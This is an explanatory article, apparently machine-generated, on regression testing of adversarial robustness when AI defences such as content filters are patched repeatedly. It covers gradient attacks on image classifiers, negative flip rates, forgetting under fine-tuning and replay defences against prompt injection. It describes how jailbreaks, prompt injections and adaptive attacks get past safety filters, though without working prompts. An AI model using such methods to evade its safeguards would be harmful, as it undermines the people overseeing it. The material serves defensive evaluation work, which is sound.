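# Regression testing of adversarial robustness when defences are patched repeatedly

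## Attacks, patches and regression tests

Adversarial robustness is the ability of an AI system to keep working correctly when someone deliberately looks for inputs that make it fail. Developers rarely achieve it in one go, so they repeatedly find a weakness, repair it and release the repaired system. Regression testing, a practice from software engineering, means checking after each repair that whatever worked before still works. For robustness, that means checking that the new version still stops the attacks the old version stopped. "Regression" here means a slide backwards, not the statistical method.

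### One round of patching

One defence is a content filter, a program (often a small language model) that reads the messages going into and out of a chatbot and blocks the ones that break the rules. An attack on the filter is a procedure that searches for rule-breaking messages that get through. A patch is any change the developer makes in response, such as retraining the filter or adding a written rule.

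Dinan, Humeau and colleagues (2019), in *Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety*, ran a simple version of this cycle. They trained a classifier on comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages to spot offensive language, then asked crowdworkers to beat it by writing messages they considered offensive but the classifier marked safe. After collecting 1,000 such messages, the researchers held some back for testing, retrained the classifier on the rest and the Wikipedia comments, and asked workers to beat the new version. They did this three times. From the second round on, a message counted only if it got past both the original classifier and the latest one.

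Companies do much the same with released products. At Sangfor Technologies, a Chinese security firm, one team used to discover each attack, analysts triaged it, annotators labelled new examples, and engineers retrained and redeployed the filter. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that each new threat took the staff between a few days and a couple of weeks. AI agents now do most of the work and finish a round in 16 to 24 hours, with about two hours of human effort.

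The round begins when someone finds an attack. Sangfor learns of attacks from customers, its own testers and security forums. OpenAI has automated the search for attacks on its Atlas browser agent. *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a language model trained by reinforcement learning to write prompt injections, which are malicious instructions hidden in the emails or web pages that the agent reads.

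To patch the defence, Sangfor's system then generates about 4,000 training examples for each threat, half harmful and half harmless. When the threat is a new subject, such as help with gambling, the harmless examples also cover that subject, because otherwise the filter could learn to block it entirely. Some patches involve more than retraining. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how government testers found several weaknesses in the company's filters. Anthropic patched some of them individually, but one discovery led it to restructure the safeguard.

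Before release, the developer needs to test that the new version still handles legitimate use as well as that the new attack fails, since a filter that blocks everything would also stop the attack. After three rounds, the classifier of Dinan and colleagues caught 86% of the offensive Wikipedia comments, up from 82%, but the share of flagged comments that were actually offensive fell from 85% to 71%. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *RvB*, therefore end each round of automated filter patching with a check on harmless queries. They also had agents repair a vulnerable web application. In a comparison system with no attacker in the loop, up to 60% of the vulnerabilities looked fixed only because the patch had broken the service.

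The choice of test examples also matters. *Persona Guardrail* (2026), which describes a filter for AI agents, splits its examples before anyone proposes a change and keeps all variants from one attack campaign on the same side of the split. Without that rule, the test would include near-copies of the attacks that prompted the patch, making the patch seem more effective than it is.

After release, attackers meet the new version and the next round begins.

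### Who the attacker is, and how to keep score

A defence is robust only relative to some attacker. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) ask every developer to state a threat model, which specifies what the attacker wants, knows and is allowed to do. For the content filter, the attacker might want a detailed answer to a forbidden question, know only whether the filter blocked a given message, and have a hundred tries. A white-box attacker knows the whole system, including its internal parameters. The paper recommends assuming that the attacker at least knows how the defence works, because this rarely stays secret.

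Threat models for images usually limit the attacker with a perturbation budget, ε (epsilon), which is the largest change the attacker may make to the input. In the most common version, no pixel may change by more than ε. Text has no equally natural measure of change, because adding "not" can reverse the meaning of a sentence, so a threat model for a filter is more likely to limit the number of attempts or the length of the conversation.

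Dai, Xiang and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, distinguish the attack space (all the inputs the attacker may use) from the attack procedure (the algorithm that searches that space). The distinction matters when an attack fails, because the space may hold no bad inputs or the procedure may have searched it badly.

Studies in this field often report robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that a classifier still gets right under a given attack, or attack success rate, the share of attempts in which an attack produces the intended failure. Anthropic reported in January 2026 that the first generation of its filters had cut the success rate of jailbreaks (messages that get a model past its safety rules) from 86% to 4.4%, while raising the refusal rate on harmless queries by 0.38%. Both measures describe a defence against a particular attack, and a stronger attack would lower robust accuracy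 or raise the attack success rate.

Evaluators put most weight on adaptive attacks, which are designed or tuned with knowledge of the defence. An off-the-shelf attack with default settings suits the defences its makers were working against, and it may fail against a new one for reasons that a competent attacker could quickly get around. Carlini and colleagues consider testing against only non-adaptive attacks to be "of very limited utility".

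### FGSM, PGD and adversarial training

Image classifiers offer the clearest examples because attacks on them can be computed with calculus. A network's loss L measures how wrong its output is for an image x with true label y. Training adjusts the network's parameters θ to reduce the loss, whereas an attacker keeps θ fixed and adjusts the pixels to increase it. The gradient ∇ₓL gives the rate at which the loss rises or falls as each pixel's value increases.

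Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM. It looks at the gradient once and moves every pixel by the full budget in whichever direction raises the loss:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y))

On images of handwritten digits, with pixel values from 0 to 1 and ε = 0.25, this single step made one network misclassify 89.4% of the test set.

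Projected gradient descent, or PGD, takes many small steps and looks at the gradient afresh before each. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the standard strong attack. One step is

xₜ₊₁ = Π[ xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xₜ, y)) ]

where xₜ is the image after t steps, α is the step size, and Π (the projection) pulls any pixel that has strayed outside the budget back to its edge.

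A made-up image of two pixels shows the difference. Both pixels start at 0.50, the budget ε is 0.10 and the step size α is 0.04. Write a and b for the changes to the first and second pixel, and suppose that the loss near this image is L = 1 + 5a + b − 40ab, with the classifier going wrong once L exceeds 1.5. At the start the gradient is (5, 1), so both signs are positive. FGSM moves both pixels up by the full 0.10, to (0.60, 0.60), where the loss is only 1.20. The attack fails. PGD sets off in the same direction but checks again on the way:

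| Step | Pixels | Loss | Gradient signs at this point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0.50, 0.50) | 1.00 | (+, +) |
| 1 | (0.54, 0.54) | 1.18 | (+, −) |
| 2 | (0.58, 0.50) | 1.40 | (+, −) |
| 3 | (0.60, 0.46) | 1.62 | (+, −) |
| 4 | (0.60, 0.42) | 1.74 | (+, −) |
| 5 | (0.60, 0.40) | 1.80 | (+, −) |

After one step, the sign of the gradient for the second pixel has flipped, so PGD starts moving that pixel in the opposite direction. The third step would take the first pixel to 0.62, so the projection brings it back to 0.60. The loss is now above 1.5 and the attack has succeeded, within the same budget in which FGSM failed.

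Adversarial training uses attacks like these to patch a network. During training, the developer attacks the network in its current state and trains it to classify the attacked images correctly. Mądry and colleagues define the aim as choosing the parameters θ that minimise the average loss, where the loss on each image is the largest that any permitted change δ can cause.

min over θ of the average of [ max over permitted δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

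Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a large network, so training approximates it with an attack, and what the network learns depends on how good the approximation is. Goodfellow and colleagues used FGSM, and their network's error on FGSM images fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. But Mądry and colleagues found that, with large perturbation budgets, networks trained on FGSM had no robustness against PGD, because they had overfitted to the narrow set of images that FGSM produces.

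Their own networks trained on PGD did much better, but robust accuracy still depended on the attack, so the figure means very little unless the attack is reported with it. On handwritten digits, one network had a robust accuracy of 95.6% against FGSM, 93.2% against PGD with 40 steps, and 89.3% against PGD with 100 steps and 20 random starting points. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, the figures were 56.1% against FGSM and 45.8% against PGD with 20 steps.

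### Regression tests, in software and in learned systems

Fixed bugs can come back when the fix is lost between versions, when it covers only the reported case, or when a redesign repeats the original mistake. So when programmers fix a bug, they write a test that triggers it, and they rerun all such tests after every later change. *Does Fixing Break Security?* (2026), a paper on language models that repair cloud configuration files, defines a security regression as a check that passed in one version and fails in the next.

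Some automatic repair tools already test for regressions. *P2Patch* (2026) describes one that keeps every exploit on its list, replays the earlier ones after hardening a program, and rejects any patch that lets one work again. According to *DeepDiff* (2026), a patch should change the program's behaviour on the input that triggered the flaw and preserve its behaviour on inputs it already handled correctly.

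The content filter can have its own regression suite, a stored set of earlier attacks that the developer reruns after every patch, either by resending the old messages or by repeating the search that found them. But regression testing works less well for a trained filter than for ordinary software. A programmer can often trace what depends on the lines a fix changes, but a trained filter has no separate lines for separate threats. When Sangfor retrains its filter to recognise jailbreaks written in classical Chinese, training adjusts weights that also handle role-play tricks and gambling advice. Sculley, Holt and colleagues at Google call this the CACE principle, "Changing Anything Changes Everything", in *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*. Stacking a small correction on top of an unchanged model can also cause problems, because the correction depends on that model, and a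 later improvement to the model can make the whole system worse.

Ma, Yang and Kästner (2023), in *(Why) Is My Prompt Getting Worse?*, measured how common such side effects are. They asked five versions of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 to label comments as toxic or not, and compared the versions in pairs. Across these updates, 10.9% of predictions went from right to wrong. Even when overall accuracy improved, the newer version nearly always got at least one previously correct answer wrong. On a set of discussions from the programming site GitHub, 90% of the newly wrong answers were on toxic discussions, the ones a filter is meant to catch, although these made up only 42.5% of the set. The models are old, and the updates were general ones rather than security patches, so the exact rates may not apply to security patches on current models.

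With so many flips, treating each prediction as a pass-or-fail test is unworkable. Ma and colleagues propose testing groups of similar inputs instead, and raising an alarm only when a group's score changes by more than a threshold. They also want tests to allow for randomness, since a language model can answer the same question differently on two runs. This approach seems sensible for ordinary accuracy but harder to accept for security. An attacker searches for inputs the model no longer gets right, rather than running into them by chance as an ordinary user does, and can reuse any they find.

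Unlike ordinary bugs, attackers also respond to the fix. *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* (2026) reports experiments in which AI agents took turns attacking and defending vulnerable software. The defender changed the code in 117 rounds, and the attacker won 115 of them. Many of these rounds came from the same continuing sessions, so they are not independent trials. In one round, a test confirmed that the original exploit no longer worked; the attacker then read the patch, and a later attack succeeded. OpenAI expects the people who attack Atlas to respond to fixes too, and doubts that anyone will ever fully solve prompt injection.

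### Two questions

Anyone who patches a defence repeatedly has to check whether it still stops both earlier attacks and weaker ones. Some theory assumes that it does. In *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security*, Majumdar and Chavan (2026) prove that repeated patching eventually covers any finite set of attacks, provided that testing keeps a chance of finding each attack not yet covered, that repairs work, and that no later patch removes protection already achieved. They assume the last condition, which they call retention, rather than proving it. They also point out that a stored test can stay in the database long after the defence has started failing it again.

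Passing harder and harder attacks does not necessarily show that a defence is robust. In a study by Dinan and colleagues, crowdworkers could earn up to five points for beating the classifier. Their average fell from 4.56 in the first round to 2.56 in the second and 1.6 in the third, while their messages came to rely less on swearing and more on negation. A developer could easily have concluded that the defence was becoming robust. The researchers then retrained the classifier on the third round's messages as well, and let the workers write replies within a conversation instead of single messages. The average rose to 2.89, because a remark that is harmless by itself can be cruel as an answer.

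## How a loss of robustness is defined and counted

A patched defence can withstand attack on more inputs than the previous version and still fail on some that the previous version handled. The change in robust accuracy shows only the net effect of these gains and losses, so a developer has to compare the two versions input by input to find the losses.

### Negative flips

Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Positive-Congruent Training*, introduced such a count for ordinary accuracy, with no attacker involved. A negative flip is an input that the old version classified correctly and the new version gets wrong. A positive flip is a mistake of the old version that the new one corrects. The negative flip rate, or NFR, is the share of all test inputs that are negative flips:

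NFR = (1/N) · Σ 1[ old version right on xᵢ and new version wrong on xᵢ ]

Here N is the number of test inputs, and 1[…] equals 1 when the statement in the brackets is true and 0 otherwise.

Retraining a network always produces some flips. Yan and colleagues compared two copies of an image classifier that differed only in their random starting weights. Both were 78.3% accurate, but they differed on 10.4% of the images. If half of those differences went each way, replacing one copy with the other would produce a negative flip rate of about 5.2% with no change in accuracy. Even replacing AlexNet, an early image network, with the much more accurate ResNet-152 produced a negative flip rate of 3%.

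For robustness, a classifier counts as "right" on an input if it withstands the attack on that input. Suppose a developer attacks two versions of a classifier on the same 1,000 inputs. The old version withstands the attack on 600 of them and the new version on 650.

| | New version withstands | New version fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version withstands | 560 | 40 | 600 |
| Old version fails | 90 | 310 | 400 |
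| Total | 650 | 350 | 1,000 |

Robust accuracy on 1,000 inputs rose from 60% to 65% because the new version gained 90 robust inputs and lost 40. The 40 lost inputs are robustness negative flips, meaning that the attack failed on them against the old version but succeeds against the new one. The two accuracy figures are not enough to calculate the number of negative flips, because a rise from 600 to 650 robust inputs could also come from 50 gains and no losses, or from 400 gains and 350 losses.

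Some definitions of a good update allow these losses. In a position paper, Dai and colleagues ask that an updated model keep its error on previously seen attacks below a chosen threshold. If the threshold is 45%, both versions in the example pass despite the 40 lost inputs. Majumdar and Chavan's proof about repeated patching assumes a much stricter condition, called retention. If protection is counted by input, a single lost input violates retention.

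The rate also depends on the denominator. The same 40 inputs are 4% of all 1,000 inputs, but 6.7% of the 600 that the old version got right. Sheng and Lu (2026) use the second denominator in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, which studies plain negative flips in language models. In one such flip, Qwen2.5 correctly named the blue whale as the loudest animal on Earth, but its successor Qwen3 chose the howler monkey.

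The choice of denominator matters most when the old version was weak. If it withstood attack on only 100 of the 1,000 inputs and the new version fails on 50 of those, the loss is 5% of all inputs but 50% of the inputs that were previously robust. The 5% figure is misleadingly reassuring because the old version withstood attack on so few inputs.

Yan and colleagues offer a third measure, the relative negative flip rate, for comparing updates between models of different accuracy. It divides the observed rate by the rate that would arise if the two versions made their mistakes independently:

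relative NFR = NFR / (old accuracy × new error rate)

In the example, if the two versions made mistakes independently, 0.60 × 0.35 = 21% of inputs would flip, or 210 inputs. The 40 observed flips are 19% of that number. A low ratio means the two versions mostly fail on the same inputs.

### Replaying an attack and searching again

A developer can rerun an old attack by replaying it, which means sending the stored inputs unchanged to the new version, or by re-optimising it, which means repeating the old search against the new version.

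The two-pixel image used earlier to explain PGD shows why replaying a stored image and running the attack again can give different results. PGD fooled the classifier by moving the pixels to (0.60, 0.40). Suppose a patch changes the loss near the image from 1 + 5a + b − 40ab to 1 + a + 5b − 40ab, and the classifier still goes wrong once the loss exceeds 1.5. When the developer replays the stored image, the loss is only 1.00, so the patch seems to have worked. But a new run of PGD reaches (0.46, 0.60) in three steps, where the loss is 1.62, so PGD still fools the patched classifier.

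Antivirus software has long had this weakness. *Regression-aware Continual Learning for Android Malware Detection* (Ghiani, Angioni and colleagues, 2025) points out that signatures reliably recognise malware the vendor has already seen but fail when someone modifies it slightly. A replay suite gives the same kind of assurance, because it covers only the exact messages or files in the store and does not test reworded messages.

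A new search can also miss failures that an earlier search found. For example, a different patch might make the loss perfectly flat around the original image but leave it above 1.5 at (0.60, 0.40). The gradient at the starting point would then be zero, so PGD would never move and would find nothing. Replaying the stored image would expose the failure. Extra steps and random starting points reduce the risk but can't remove it.

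It makes sense to run both replay and re-optimisation. Replay needs about one query per stored input and tests something an attacker can do with no skill. Re-optimisation needs far more queries and tests whether the attack method still works. Neither will find an attack method that isn't in the suite.

### What the published flip rate tracks

Angioni, Demetrio and colleagues (2024), in *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates*, coined the term "robustness negative flip". Their rate re-optimises the attack against both versions:

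RNF rate = (1/N) · Σ 1[ old version right on x′ᵢ and new version wrong on x″ᵢ ]

The attack starts from the same original image xᵢ and stays within the same perturbation budget for both versions. It produces x′ᵢ against the old version and x″ᵢ against the new one, and these are usually different images. The rate is therefore calculated over original inputs, not individual adversarial examples. A photograph of a dog counts as a flip if the attack found no altered copy that fooled the old version but found one that fools the new version, even if no stored adversarial image has started working again.

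Counting by input also misses some real losses. Suppose the old version misclassified one altered copy of the photograph but classified another correctly, and the new version misclassifies both. The new version has lost robustness to the second copy, but the photograph can't count as a negative flip because it was already in the "old version fails" row. In the worked example, the 310 inputs on which both versions fail could include losses of this sort, and only a replay of stored altered copies would reveal them.

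The opposite error can also occur, when the old version was never robust on the photograph but the search missed the altered copy that would have fooled it. A quick check is to send x″ᵢ to the old version. If it fools that version as well, the update did not cause a loss of robustness on that photograph. Angioni and colleagues argue that current attack algorithms, used carefully, estimate the flip rate reliably. That seems reasonable for image classifiers, where attackers can follow gradients, but less certain where the search is noisier.

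If the old version was robust on an image and the new version misclassifies it even without alteration, the image counts as both kinds of flip. Angioni and colleagues found very few such images.

### Seven image classifiers

Angioni and colleagues were the first to measure robustness negative flips. They took seven classifiers from RobustBench, a public benchmark that ranks image classifiers by robustness, and labelled them M1 to M7 from least to most robust. All seven sort small CIFAR-10 photographs into ten classes. They attacked each classifier on 2,000 test images with AutoPGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size, using 50 steps and a maximum change of 8/255 per pixel. They then treated every ordered pair of classifiers as an update in which one replaced the other.

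Even when the new classifier was more robust on average, roughly 2% to 6% of the test images were robustness negative flips. Multiplying out the published percentages for three of these updates gives the numbers of images lost and gained:

| Update | Robust accuracy | Images lost | Images gained | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M3 to M5 | 58.45% to 59.35% | 126 | 144 | 18 |
| M5 to M7 | 59.35% to 63.30% | 99 | 178 | 79 |
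| M1 to M7 | 55.85% to 63.30% | 65 | 214 | 149 |

The update from M3 to M5 improved robustness by 0.9 percentage points overall, but the same attack now succeeded on 126 images where it had failed against M3, about one in nine of all such images. The update from M1 to M7 brought a much larger improvement, yet the number of newly vulnerable images was only about half as large.

The seven classifiers come from separate research projects, with different architectures and training methods. Nobody built M5 by repairing M3, so these updates are not patches in the usual sense. Some of the flips may just be ordinary disagreement between separately trained networks. The relative rate for the update from M3 to M5 is about 27%. Yan and colleagues measured 30% for plain negative flips when they trained the same small network twice. The two figures measure different things, but their closeness suggests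 that chance differences between networks could account for much of the loss.

The 126 images are exposed to an attacker whatever the cause. But the cause matters for predicting what a real patch will do, because a developer who fine-tunes an existing network starts from the old weights and might hope to keep the old behaviour. Yan and colleagues tried this for ordinary accuracy and still found negative flips. The next section covers training methods that reduce them.

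The experiment also used one attack at one budget. A stronger attack would find more failures in both versions. The flip rate would rise if most of the extra failures were in the new version, and fall if they showed that the old version was never robust on the images counted as lost.

### Malware detectors

Angioni and colleagues expected to find the same problem in malware detection, where vendors update their models constantly, but left it to future work. Ghiani and colleagues have since measured a simpler quantity, plain negative flips, in detectors of malicious Android apps. They updated the detectors every three months on new data and checked, after each update, which files the previous version had caught and the new one missed. This is a replay test, because the files were unchanged. They did not search for modified malware that might get past each version.

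On one collection of 75,000 apps from 2017 to 2019, a small neural network trained only on the newest apps at each update lost an average of 3.17% of the malware. Two methods designed to stop networks forgetting earlier data did no better, at 3.40% and 3.46%. Simpler linear detectors lost up to 6.44%, and a deeper network that reads the apps' code lost 7.08%. Retraining the small network on all the data so far cut its loss to 1.16%, but this takes more computation as the collection grows. These rates are shares of all the malware tested. The losses are somewhat larger as shares of the malware previously caught, since the small network caught only about 84% of the total.

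Flips were also much more common among malware than among harmless apps. When the small network was trained only on new apps, it began to flag just 0.48% of the harmless apps it had previously accepted. Because most of the apps are harmless, an overall flip rate would have been much lower than the rate for malware. Evaluations of security products should report the two rates separately, as Ghiani and colleagues do.

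A malicious file that a detector used to catch but misses after an update is a practical problem, because the attacker can send it again unchanged. But a 3% loss at each update doesn't mean that the detector has lost 30% after ten updates. Later updates can recover some files, and the same files may alternate between being caught and missed.

Comparing each version only with its immediate predecessor can also hide a lasting loss. If the third version stops detecting a malicious file and the fourth still misses it, the fourth has no flip for that file because the third had already missed it. The detector could go through several updates with a flip rate of zero and still miss malware that its second version caught. For a repeatedly patched defence, the better reference is a record of every input that any earlier version withstood.

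### Several attacks at once

After a few rounds, the regression suite will contain several attacks, and the developer will want to summarise the results. One summary is average robust accuracy, the mean of the separate scores. A stricter one is union accuracy, the share of test inputs on which none of the attacks succeeds:

union accuracy = (1/N) · Σ 1[ no attack in the set succeeds on xᵢ ]

Union accuracy can't exceed the lowest accuracy under any single attack, but it can be far lower. If the model classifies 60% of inputs correctly under each of two attacks, its union accuracy is 60% when both attacks succeed on the same inputs and 20% when the sets of inputs they succeed on overlap as little as possible.

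*Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* (Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues, 2025) includes a table that shows what each summary can hide. The researchers trained a CIFAR-10 classifier against one attack, then fine-tuned it three times, each time only on a new attack. The ℓ₂ attack limits the overall size of the change to the image, while the ℓ∞ attack limits the change to any one pixel. StAdv bends the image slightly by shifting pixels, and ReColor changes its colours. After each stage, the researchers tested the classifier against all four attacks, including those not yet used in training. All the figures are percentages.

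| Latest training attack | ℓ₂ | StAdv | ℓ∞ | ReColor | Average | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ₂ | 69.70 | 2.08 | 28.41 | 44.94 | 36.28 | 1.24 |
| StAdv | 45.45 | 54.50 | 6.09 | 41.98 | 37.00 | 5.87 |
| ℓ∞ | 70.53 | 11.17 | 41.63 | 63.46 | 46.70 | 7.74 |
| ReColor | 66.47 | 3.93 | 29.60 | 69.03 | 42.26 | 2.49 |

In the update from the second row to the third, robust accuracy against StAdv, the attack that the developer had just patched, fell from 54.50% to 11.17%. The average still rose by almost ten points, because gains of between 21 and 36 points on the other three attacks outweighed the loss of 43. Union accuracy rose too. The patch was therefore a success by both measures, even though an attacker who can choose between methods will use StAdv.

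Union accuracy, which is supposed to capture the worst case, hid the loss for a different reason. In the second row, the model was weakest against ℓ∞ attacks, which kept union accuracy below 6.09%. The patch fixed that weakness but created a slightly less severe one elsewhere, so union accuracy rose. A worst-case score measures how severe the worst weakness is but not which type of attack exposes it, so a developer who watches only that score won't notice when a different type becomes the most damaging.

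The same update looks like an improvement or a large loss depending on which attacks are in the union. If the developer counts only ℓ₂ and StAdv, the two attacks known before the patch, union accuracy fell from 41.05% in the second row to at most 11.17% in the third. Adding attacks to the suite can only lower union accuracy or leave it unchanged, even when the model stays the same. Comparing the union over last month's suite with the union over this month's longer one therefore mixes changes in the defence with changes in the test. Both versions should be tested on the same set, and a separate score for the attacks that were already in the suite before the patch is also useful.

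Pooled scores for language models raise the same difficulty. In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, Franco (2026) tested three Anthropic models on the same 7,826 harmful requests with two automated attacks: TAP, which repeatedly rewrites a request in response to the model's replies, and PAP, which rewords it once to make it persuasive. The pooled success rate was 5.76% against Opus 4.8, 2.72% against Fable 5 and 8.19% against the newer Fable 5.1. Between the two Fable models, TAP's success rate rose from 5.02% to 8.75% and PAP's from 0.42% to 7.63%, so PAP accounts for about two-thirds of the additional successes. Part of the increase may come from the newer attacker model that Franco used against Fable 5.1.

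The full version-by-attack table avoids many of these problems, provided that each column really contains the same test. An attack's name doesn't guarantee this. *REPLICANT* (2026) compares two malware detectors, one trained against an attack called REPLICANT and the other against an attack called APG. With the attackers limited to the changes available during training, the success rates were:

| Detector trained against | REPLICANT attack | APG attack |
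|---|---|---|
| REPLICANT | 8.7% | 14.6% |
| APG | 49.5% | 26.6% |

If each detector had been tested only against the attack used to train it, the results would have been 8.7% and 26.6%, and the table would lack its worst figure. The researchers then restored the attackers' ways of altering a program, 10% of the full range at a time, and both detectors became easier to beat. A column headed "APG" would therefore refer to a different attack at each stage, so its heading also needs to state the budget and the attacker's other abilities.

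Even a complete table with careful headings contains only totals. In the worked example, its two cells would be 60% and 65%, which would not show the 40 lost inputs. The table also can't give the union accuracy, which depends on whether the attacks succeed on the same inputs. All of these can be calculated from the raw record, which has one result for each input, attack and version and takes little space. If the developer also keeps the altered inputs, they can replay them against the next version.

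## How a patch weakens protection against earlier attacks, and how to prevent it

Developers often patch a trained model by fine-tuning it, which means training it a little longer on new examples. If all the new examples come from the latest attack, nothing in the training rewards the model for staying robust to earlier attacks. Neural networks tend to lose old skills when they learn new ones, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting, and they can lose robustness to an attack in the same way.

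### How fine-tuning moves the boundary too far

A made-up classifier illustrates the mechanism. It takes two measurements of an input, u and v, and computes the score w₁u + w₂v. It classifies the input in this example correctly whenever the score is positive. The input has u = 1 and v = 1, and the weights start at (1, 3), so the score is 4. Attack A can lower u by up to 1.5, and attack B can lower v by up to 1.5. The classifier withstands A, which can only lower the score to 2.5, but not B, which can lower it to −0.5.

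The developer now fine-tunes on the input that B produced, (1, −0.5). With the usual two-class loss, every training step raises w₁ and lowers w₂ by half as much. Once w₁ has risen by t, the weights are (1 + t, 3 − 0.5t).

| Movement t | Weights | Score, no attack | Score under A | Score under B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 3) | 4.0 | 2.5 | −0.5 |
| 1 | (2, 2.5) | 4.5 | 1.5 | 0.75 |
| 3 | (4, 1.5) | 5.5 | −0.5 | 3.25 |

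The patch starts working at t = 0.4, and the classifier withstands both attacks until t = 2.5. Training continues past that point because raising the score on B's input keeps reducing the loss, and A starts to succeed. The score on the unaltered input also rises, so a test of ordinary accuracy would not reveal the problem. If the developer had included A's input in the training, that input would have pulled the weights back as soon as its score got low.

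### Four attacks in a row on CIFAR-10

Dai and colleagues call the repeated version of this process continual robust training. The developer trains a network against the attacks known at release, then briefly fine-tunes it whenever a new attack appears. In the CIFAR-10 experiment from the previous section, the network trained for 100 epochs (passes through the training images) on the ℓ₂ attack, then for 10 epochs each on the image-bending StAdv attack, the ℓ∞ attack and the colour-shifting ReColor attack, in that order.

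When each stage used only the newest attack, robust accuracy changed as follows:

| Attack | Just after its own patch | After the last patch | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ₂ | 69.70% | 66.47% | −3.23 |
| StAdv | 54.50% | 3.93% | −50.57 |
| ℓ∞ | 41.63% | 29.60% | −12.03 |
| ReColor | 69.03% | 69.03% | 0 |

Testing each patch only against the attack it was meant to stop would have produced four scores averaging 58.7%. The final network averaged 42.3%, and its union accuracy was 2.49%. StAdv accuracy fell almost to its pre-patch level of 2.08%. Accuracy on unaltered images ended at 90.41%, less than a percentage point below where it started.

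Sood, Gungor and Rosing (2026), in *COPA*, a study of prompt injection covered below, summarise such losses with a measure called backward transfer. It is the average change in the last column, leaving out the final attack, which has had no time to be forgotten:

backward transfer = (1/(T − 1)) · Σ (score on attack j after the last patch − score on attack j just after its own patch)

T is the number of attacks, and the sum runs over all but the last. For the table above, backward transfer is −21.9 percentage points.

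Backward transfer compares accuracy at only two points in time, so it can miss a loss that a later patch reverses. Accuracy against ℓ₂ attacks fell from 69.70% to 45.45% after the StAdv patch, then recovered to 70.53% after the ℓ∞ patch, although that patch used no ℓ₂ images. Training against ℓ∞ attacks probably helped against ℓ₂ attacks because both make small changes to pixel values, whereas StAdv moves pixels around. The recovery was lucky, and the model was still more vulnerable to ℓ₂ attacks between the two patches.

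More fine-tuning made the forgetting worse, as in the two-weight example. Increasing it from 10 to 25 epochs per patch lowered StAdv accuracy after the ℓ∞ patch from 11.17% to 8.79%. Final union accuracy with 25 epochs was 1.92%.

A second experiment, with the attacks in the order ℓ∞, StAdv, ReColor, ℓ₂, suggests that a network of this size can avoid much of the drop in accuracy on earlier attacks. Patching against StAdv alone cut ℓ∞ accuracy from 51.44% to 31.14%. Fine-tuning the same network on both attacks kept ℓ∞ accuracy above 44%, with StAdv accuracy about as high as after the StAdv-only patch, so most of the drop was due to forgetting. How the attacks are combined also matters, since a network trained from scratch on the average of the two losses reached only 30.05% accuracy against ℓ∞.

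### Training on the old attacks again

The obvious way to preserve protection against earlier attacks is to keep training on them. Researchers call this replay, but in the image experiments the developer re-optimises each old attack against the current network instead of reusing stored images.

Dai and colleagues tried two versions. In one, called MAX, the developer runs every known attack on every training image and trains on whichever result has the highest loss. This targets union accuracy directly, but each new attack makes all later patches slower. The three patches took 4.00, 5.62 and 8.45 hours.

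The cheaper version, adapted from a method by Croce and Hein, runs one attack per batch of images and picks it at random in proportion to how badly the network currently handles it:

probability of choosing attack P = error under P / sum of the errors under all known attacks

If the network's error rate is 60% under one attack and 20% under another, three-quarters of the batches use the first attack. When fine-tuning starts to weaken protection against an earlier attack, the error rate under that attack rises, so more batches use it. Each patch took about 2.3 hours, however many attacks were known.

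Both versions prevented the collapse. Final union accuracy was 36.02% with MAX and 29.44% with sampling by error, compared with 2.49% for training on the newest attack alone. Both reduced ordinary accuracy somewhat, to 83.64% with MAX and 86.64% with sampling by error.

A developer can re-optimise an old attack only if it has the attack procedure. In their earlier position paper, Dai and colleagues distinguish this case from a harder one, in which the developer has only the altered inputs that someone sent to the deployed system. A company whose chatbot has been attacked is often in the harder case, because it has logs of the malicious messages but not the program or person that wrote them. It can train on the logged messages again, but the network may learn to resist only those messages and not the method that produced them.

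Sood and colleagues used stored messages to train a language model, Llama 3.1 8B, against nine kinds of prompt injection in turn. Their store holds only 60 examples, each consisting of an attack, a safe response and an unsafe response. To decide which to reuse, they compute a margin that measures how strongly the current model prefers the safe response:

m = log(probability of the safe response) − log(probability of the unsafe response)

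They then draw examples with probability proportional to exp(−m/η), where η controls how strongly the choice favours hard cases. With η = 1, an example with a margin of 0 is drawn about seven times as often as one with a margin of 2. The researchers recompute all the margins before each new stage, because a margin recorded several patches ago would not show whether the model has since forgotten the example.

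Their backward transfer was 0.119 higher than that of the best competing defence, on a scale where 1 is complete success, and their average score was 0.156 higher. All the defences faced the same sequence of attacks. These scores come from fixed test prompts of each kind, so they show that the model still resists familiar kinds of message. In a separate test, attacks that used gradients to search for effective wording succeeded less than 6% of the time, compared with 74% against the undefended model and 25% against an earlier defence, SecAlign.

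### Limiting how far an attack can move the output

Replay protects against the attacks included in training. Developers can also make the network less sensitive to altered inputs in general, in the hope that its protection will depend less on any one attack.

Before an image classifier chooses a class, it gives each class a number, called a logit, and the highest logit wins. Dai and colleagues prove that if no attack can move the logits far, the network's losses under two different attacks can't be far apart. Write h(x) for the list of logits on image x, and d₁(x) for the greatest distance that attack 1 can move it:

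d₁(x) = max over images x′ that attack 1 may produce from x of ‖h(x′) − h(x)‖₂

The distance ‖·‖₂ is ordinary straight-line distance, and d₂(x) is the same quantity for attack 2. If L₁ and L₂ are the network's average losses under the two attacks, and L₁ is the larger, then with high probability over a random sample of n images,

L₁ − L₂ ≤ M · (1/n) · Σ [d₁(xᵢ) + d₂(xᵢ)] + D

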